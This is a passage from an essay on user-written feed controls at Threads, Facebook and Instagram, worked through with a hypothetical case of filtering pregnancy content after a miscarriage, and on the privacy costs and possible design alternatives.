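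Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes a way for users of Threads, its app for short text posts, to adjust their feeds. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. The request changes the feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. A public request suits Meta's example of avoiding talk of a television show one hasn't caught up on, but someone who wanted to avoid talk of miscarriage would have to say so publicly.

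Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) reports that Threads added "Your Algo" on 16 June 2026. Сизов's Ukrainian article *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (2026) reports that the feature keeps requests private and lets users choose whether each request lasts one, three or seven days.

Facebook followed in October. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, describes a chatbot prompt in the main feed and Reels that lets users add or remove interests. After someone taps "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they disliked and let them answer in their own words. This addresses the vagueness that 13 of the 15 people in the formative study complained about.

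All of these controls work with topics. Meta's *User Control*, a list of its feed settings, describes them as a way to enter preferences about "interest topics". A topic is less exact than a circumstance. "Less about weddings" only partly fits the widow's request, because it would also cover her niece's wedding. The software also has to recognise the topic. In an early trial of the Instagram version, Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* found a skiing clip labelled as snowboarding. It also noted that users could not ask for fewer advertisements, which were the subject of Gillian Brockell's complaint after her stillbirth.

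In their announcements, the companies explain how to use the controls but give no figures on how much unwanted material the controls remove or whether users feel better for using them. Outside researchers could audit the controls fairly easily by giving two accounts the same viewing history, as the TikTok audit did, and typing an instruction into only one.

Meta measured the effect of reranking Reels by predicted survey answers. But the survey was only about interest, so the results don't show whether the new ranking kept anyone from seeing a video that was painful because of something in their life.

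A more direct experiment would recruit people who want to avoid a subject and turn on the written instructions of a randomly chosen half. A week later, the researchers would ask both groups whether anything in their feeds had hurt them and whether they had missed anything they wanted. They would also have to count the posts, because Stray and colleagues point out that users may not notice even large effects of a control that works. If 4 percent of one group and 3 percent of the other reported a painful post, detecting that difference with 80 percent probability would take about 5,300 people in each group. A company could find that many people in an afternoon, but a university study with 24 volunteers would be far too small.

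### "Nothing about pregnancy until I say so"

Suppose that Miriam's pregnancy ends at 20 weeks, and she types "Nothing about pregnancy until I say so" into a social network's settings. The software has to interpret each part of that sentence to turn it into a filter.

The chatbot asks her whether "pregnancy" also includes births, baby showers and older children. She says it includes births and baby showers but not older children, because she loves seeing her nephews.

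To show her "nothing" about pregnancy, the software must remove those posts instead of ranking them lower. Suppose ordinary posts score 0.2 and the site subtracts 0.5 from anything about pregnancy. Her sister's announcement, which everyone in the family has liked, might score 0.9. After the penalty, it still scores 0.4 and goes to the top of her feed.

"Until I say so" means the rule has no end date and only Miriam can cancel it. If she looks up a medical question about her pregnancy, the software must not treat the search as cancelling the rule.

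The stored rule therefore reads: "Hide posts about pregnancy, births and baby showers. No end date. Ignore later behaviour." The next morning a model reads the text of four posts, as DiscomfortFilter did, and compares each with the rule:

| Post | Topics the model finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A cousin's scan picture, captioned "Our little one at 12 weeks" | Pregnancy | Hidden, correctly |
| A colleague's photo from a marathon | Running | Shown, correctly |
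| A friend's photo of two big pairs of boots and one tiny pair, captioned "June can't come soon enough" | Summer | Shown, wrongly |
| "Pregnancy loss group: Thursday's meeting is now in room 4" | Pregnancy, meetings | Hidden, wrongly |

A model that processes images as well as text would probably interpret the boots correctly, and Miriam could widen the rule to cover hints that someone is expecting a baby. But a wider rule will also catch more posts unrelated to her loss, such as a friend's message that she is "expecting" visitors in June.

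The hidden notice about the support group may do more damage, because Miriam cannot know that she missed it, and on Thursday she goes to the wrong room. Once she discovers the mistake, she can add an exception for the group, as the Zhihu user did for her novel. But to discover it, she has to read the log of removed posts, which lists what she asked not to see. The software could make this easier for her by grouping the log by source and hiding the text, so that she sees only "1 post from your Thursday group" and can choose whether to open it.

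Then she sees an advertisement for the yellow paint she had bought for the nursery. Other people wouldn't connect the paint with pregnancy, and her instruction doesn't mention it. Even a system that interpreted every post perfectly would let the advertisement through, because it can't distinguish between users with identical records. She could add a rule about the paint, but only after seeing the advertisement.

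On Threads, Miriam's instruction would lapse after seven days at most. To keep it active for six months, she would have to enter it 26 times and think about why each time. With "Dear Algo", she would need about 60 public posts.

### The price of telling a site

To get her filter, Miriam tells a company about the subject she can least bear to discuss. A list of hidden topics can be more revealing than a list of interests. Many people read about miscarriage out of curiosity or for work, but someone who asks never to see it again has probably been hurt by it. Liu, Li and colleagues give an example that shows this difficulty, though they present it as a success. A patient with a mental illness feels that recommendations for health products invade their privacy, so they write the rule "I do not want to see content related to mental health", and anyone who reads the rule can guess why they wrote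 it.

The company could also use the instruction to target advertising. A fertility clinic, for example, might pay well to reach women who have just asked to see nothing about pregnancy. This would violate contextual integrity, because Miriam shared the information in order to be left alone. Neither Instagram in its announcement nor Meta in the one for Threads mentions whether typed requests can influence advertising. Kovacs and colleagues cite a report that YouTube repeatedly showed fertility advertisements to infertile women who had tried to opt out, so Miriam would have some reason to worry.

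A site could infer who is vulnerable so that Miriam wouldn't have to disclose it herself. *The Users Aren't Alright* (Milton and Chancellor, 2022) considers this for people with mental illness. Researchers already have methods for detecting depression and suicide risk from online behaviour, and a recommender could use them to avoid making things worse. The paper calls the idea "ethically complicated" because of privacy and data retention. Miriam would also lose the choice of whether to disclose, and she couldn't correct a guess she didn't know about. If every baby vanished from the feed on a tablet she shares with her mother, her mother might work out the news before Miriam told her.

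Detection leads to a second conflict, over whose wishes count. Stray and colleagues ask what a site should do if it can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that diet videos are bad for such people, but the user has asked for diet videos. Hiding the videos could prevent serious harm, but the company would be secretly diagnosing the user and overruling them because of that diagnosis. Written instructions from users avoid this conflict, which is a good reason to prefer them when people can write them.

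The language model can add problems of its own. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025), Herlihy, Xi and three colleagues at Pinterest warn of "sanitization", which can arise when a user's input fits badly with the designer's aims or the model's built-in tendencies. They add that well-meant safety measures can cause such harms. Miriam might search for other women's accounts of losing a baby and get soothing articles about self-care instead.

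### Protection that reveals less

One reply is to keep the sensitive fact on the user's own device. DiscomfortFilter did this in part. It stored the profile, rules and log on participants' computers but sent the text to a language model running elsewhere. The evidence that a small model could do the job locally is indirect. Liu, Li and colleagues ran an offline test on news data with a model of 3.8 billion parameters, small enough for some phones. It predicted which of four articles a person would click about as well as some commercial models did, but the researchers did not test it on deciding what to hide.

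The tool requires considerable computation. For each item, it calls the model once for analysis and once more for each rule, so applying ten rules to 1,093 items a week takes about 12,000 calls. A browser extension also cannot change the apps in which most people use these sites unless the companies allow it.

Local processing also doesn't keep everything from the platform. If Liu, Li and colleagues are right that Zhihu adapted to what the tool hid, Zhihu was learning from the absence of clicks. A site that never received Miriam's rule could still detect that she used to open every post about prams and now opens none. That change would reveal less than the rule itself, and the site could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

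A second reply is to let requests expire. The short periods on Threads show that a company can build this, and the 11 people who feared that a temporary wish would become permanent show that there is demand. However, an instruction can stop affecting the feed while its record stays on a server, and the descriptions of the Threads controls don't mention deletion. A week is also far too short for grief. It would suit Miriam better if the site kept her request for longer and then deleted it unless she renewed it, as long as the reminder said only that one of her settings was about to end.

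An unobtrusive default requires the least from users and gives everyone a little protection without identifying who needs it. Milton and Chancellor suggest looking at the products instead of the people. They found a shop recommending an appetite suppressant and a weight loss supplement alongside caffeine pills, and ask whether weight loss supplements should be eligible for recommendation at all. If they were excluded, customers could still search for them, and nobody would have to detect an eating disorder.

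The warning labels allow a rough estimate of how much such defaults would withhold. Of the 306,111 fan fiction stories, 930 carry a warning for miscarriage, so leaving these out of unrequested recommendations would affect about 3 stories in 1,000. Childbirth appears in about 4 percent. Among the films, at least 11 percent include the death of a parent, and a default meant to spare the recently bereaved would withhold all of them from everyone. These figures are shares of a catalogue, not of what people watch, and no experiment has compared users with and without such a default. But they suggest that a site should filter rare and painful subjects by default for everyone, and common ones only for users who ask.
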